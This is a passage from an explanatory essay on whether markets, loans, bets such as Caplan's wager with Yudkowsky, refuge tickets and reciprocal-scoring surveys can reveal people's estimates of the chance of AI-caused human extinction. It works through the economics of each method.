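Chow and colleagues replied that this objection "proves too much". Every trader who thinks a price is wrong needs the rest of the market to agree eventually, so the same objection would rule out all such trades. They added that some investors already take advanced AI seriously. Masayoshi Son, for instance, raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. In their view, refusing the bet makes sense only for someone who expects an overnight catastrophe and doubts that markets anticipate the future well.

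The first part of the reply overlooks when the trader gets paid. A trader who has correctly foreseen a company's bankruptcy doesn't need to persuade anyone, because the trade pays off when the company fails, but a trader who foresees extinction has to be paid before it happens. Son's fund shows that some investors expect a boom, not that they will become afraid. But Yudkowsky's argument is weaker if AI becomes visibly more dangerous over several years, or if it speeds up growth before it kills anyone, as another participant in the discussion expected. Interest rates could then rise in time for the trader to enjoy the profit.

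### Borrowing and spending now

Chow and colleagues also suggest a bet that pays even if nobody else ever comes to fear extinction. A person who expects extinction can take out a long-term loan and spend the money now, perhaps on work to make AI safer, and will never have to repay it if the world ends.

In their example, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year can borrow $10 at zero interest with an expected repayment of only $5. The loan remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%, when a 50% chance of repaying $20 makes the expected repayment equal to the $10 borrowed. A 10% chance of extinction within the decade justifies paying only about one percentage point more in annual interest on a ten-year loan.

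A lender is hard to find. One commenter under *AGI and the EMH* pointed out that nobody offers unsecured loans for consumption or donations with most of the money due in fifteen years or more, because most people who wanted such a loan would default. Some student loans come close, but the borrower has to spend the money on education.

Having to post collateral removes much of the benefit of borrowing. If a person has to pledge $100 of shares to borrow $100, they can spend no more than if they had sold the shares. The lender may also demand more collateral when markets move, forcing the borrower to end the bet years before the catastrophe they foresaw.

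Borrowing in the expectation of extinction is also expensive if the borrower is wrong. Someone who borrows $50,000 at 5% above inflation and repays it in one sum after fifteen years will owe about $104,000 in today's money. They may also have saved little, because they didn't expect to need savings.

Large institutions could borrow more cheaply, but their managers have little reason to. A pension fund has to plan for payments after 2045 whatever its managers believe about AI, and another commenter thought ignoring those payments would be borderline illegal.

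Even a large loan would not clearly show that the borrower fears extinction. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich has the same reason to borrow as someone who expects to die, and someone who doesn't intend to repay has an even stronger reason.

### A contract on extinction itself

A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct should cost nothing, however likely traders think extinction is, because nobody could use the money. It could still trade above zero, but for reasons that have little to do with the probability of extinction.

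One reason to buy the extinction contract is the hope of reselling it. A trader might pay 5 cents, planning to sell for 15 cents after the next frightening incident. The trade is worthwhile if the chance of such an incident is above one in three. Whoever pays 15 cents then needs an even more frightened buyer, and the last holder gets nothing. If everyone knew the date of extinction, nobody would buy on the final day, so nobody would buy on the day before, and the price would be zero from the start. Since nobody knows the date, the contract can keep changing hands at a price that depends on how alarmed each trader expects the others to become.

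The price can also be positive because a bet ties up money. On the exchange described earlier, which pays no interest, a dollar due in four years was worth 82 cents. The side of the contract that pays if people are still alive is therefore worth only 82 cents, even to someone who sees no danger. This means the extinction side could be listed at any price up to 18 cents without giving anyone a reason to bet against it. An observer might read 18 cents as an 18% chance of extinction when every trader thinks the chance is zero.

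On the play-money site Manifold, one question deals with extinction in its rules. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* asks whether Yudkowsky will admit that he was wrong in that event. If every human dies within 24 months of the economy becoming mostly automated, the question resolves to "N/A", which cancels the bets. Its price is therefore explicitly a forecast for futures with survivors. Real-money contracts need no such rule, because traders already ignore the futures in which they can't collect. (The rule would also need a survivor to apply it.)

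### A bet in which the sceptic pays first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet on extinction that lets both sides collect. According to *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth.

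This is a loan that Yudkowsky repays only if people survive. Doubling the money in 13 years is an interest rate of about 5.5% a year after inflation (2^(1/13) is about 1.055). If Yudkowsky were otherwise indifferent between $100 in 2017 and $100 of the same purchasing power in 2030, he should accept only if he put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 50% or higher.

But most people would pay some interest to have money 13 years sooner, even if they saw no danger. Let i be the yearly rate that Yudkowsky would pay for that reason alone. To him, $100 in 2017 is then worth as much as a certain 100 × (1 + i)^13 in 2030. He expects to repay 200 × (1 − p), where p is his probability of extinction. The bet is worthwhile if

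p > 1 − (1 + i)^13 / 2

| Rate he would pay without any danger (i) | Lowest probability of extinction at which he should accept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

To infer a minimum probability from the bet, one therefore has to know how much Yudkowsky valued having the money early and on what terms he could have borrowed elsewhere. If a bank had offered him the same kind of loan at 4%, he should have taken that instead, however likely he thought extinction was.

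The minimum probability is lower still if Yudkowsky might not pay, for example because he could die of something else before 2030 or be broke. If he saw a 10% chance of not paying, and i is 1%, the minimum probability falls from 43% to 37%.

The bet doesn't prove that Caplan is very confident either. If he could have earned 1% a year after inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $114, so the bet was worth taking if he thought the chance of receiving the $200 was above 57%. Under that assumption, accepting the bet shows only that he put the chance of extinction or non-payment below 43%. His description of the worry as "fanciful" is much clearer evidence of what he believes.

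A guarantee of repayment would make the bet safer for Caplan but worthless to Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky had to keep $200 in a locked account until 2030, he would have less to spend before the world ended than if he had refused the bet. Without a guarantee, the sceptic has to trust someone who expects never to repay. Such bets are therefore hard to turn into a large market among strangers, where prices could combine many people's beliefs. Because the stake was only $100, either man might also have accepted poor odds to make his views public.

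Greg Colbourn, who is also worried about AI, later accepted $250 from Caplan in return for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, with the same deadline. In 2024 he made a larger bet with another sceptic, who gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn promised €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. That is an interest rate of about 20% a year. Colbourn explained that otherwise he could borrow only against his cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. That loan would have tied up his savings as collateral. The 20% therefore reflects his limited access to credit as well as his fear of AI.

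### Refuges, warning signs and surveys

People could also trade things that keep their value in a disaster, bet on events that people would survive, or reward forecasters before anyone knows the outcome.

| | Payment | When, and to whom | Belief it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuge ticket | A place in a refuge | During the disaster, to the ticket holder | The chance of a disaster in which the refuge would save lives |
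| Contract on a warning sign | Money | After the event, to surviving holders | The chance of an event that people survive, adjusted for the value of money afterwards |
| Survey with reciprocal scoring | Money or points | Soon after the survey, to the best forecasters | What forecasters expect other forecasters to say |

The economist Robin Hanson proposed tradable tickets to refuges. Money may be useless in a disaster, but a place in a well-stocked bunker could be worth more than ever, so a rise in ticket prices would suggest growing fear.

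To convert a ticket price into a probability of disaster, an observer needs to know how well buyers expect the refuge to work. Suppose a buyer would pay $5,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. If the buyer sees a 2% chance of disaster and thinks the refuge would save them in a quarter of cases, the ticket lowers their chance of death by 0.5 percentage points and is worth $25,000. It would be worth the same to a buyer who saw a 50% chance of disaster but gave the refuge only a 1% chance of working. This problem is severe for AI, because a system capable of killing everyone else could probably also reach the people in the refuge. Tickets could be almost free either because buyers felt safe or because they thought no refuge would help.

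Comparing tickets for different years would remove some of the uncertainty. If a ticket valid only in 2035 cost twice as much as one valid only in 2030, buyers would presumably think a survivable disaster was about twice as likely in 2035. The value they place on their own lives would cancel out, as would the quality of the refuge if it stayed the same. But tickets would be scarce, so the prices would mostly reflect the fears of people rich enough to bid for them. As with the extinction contract, some buyers would only be hoping to resell.

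A contract on a warning sign of extinction might pay $1 if an AI system kills at least a million people before 2035. Bettors would not need a bunker to collect, because the contract pays while there are still survivors. It also meets a condition Yudkowsky sets for prediction markets, that people must later be able to observe the result and agree on it.

Suppose the contract costs a tenth as much as a bond that pays on the same date. If survivors would value a dollar four times as much after the disaster, as in the earlier examples of partial collapse, the price would imply that traders put the chance of the disaster at 2.7% rather than 10%. To estimate the probability of extinction, an observer would also need to know how often such a disaster leads to extinction and how likely extinction is without one happening first. The contract's price provides neither number. If traders expect AI to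 kill everyone suddenly, the contract could be very cheap even though they greatly fear extinction.

The same limitation applies to a bet about broader economic change. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. A fourfold rise in world output would count. Karnofsky can't collect if everyone dies, so the terms he accepts reflect how likely he thinks dramatic change is in futures where people survive.

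Surveys can reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. In *reciprocal scoring*, the organisers divide forecasters into two groups, ask each person to predict the other group's median answer, and pay those who come closest. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, their best strategy is to try to find the right answer themselves. They are paid within weeks, so the chance of dying before 2035 has almost no effect on their answers. The survey therefore avoids the survival bias of a contract that pays in 2035.

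This method rewards agreement even when the agreed answer is wrong. A forecaster who privately sees a 20% chance of extinction, but expects the other group's median to be 3%, should answer 3%. Organisers can't check later whether agreement has led to accurate forecasts of extinction, as they can with questions that get settled, so a survey of this kind may tell us more about which opinions forecasters consider normal than about how likely they think extinction is. To learn what forecasters believe, organisers could ask each of them directly and pay everyone the same amount. This would remove any financial reason to hide an answer, but also any financial reason to think hard about it.
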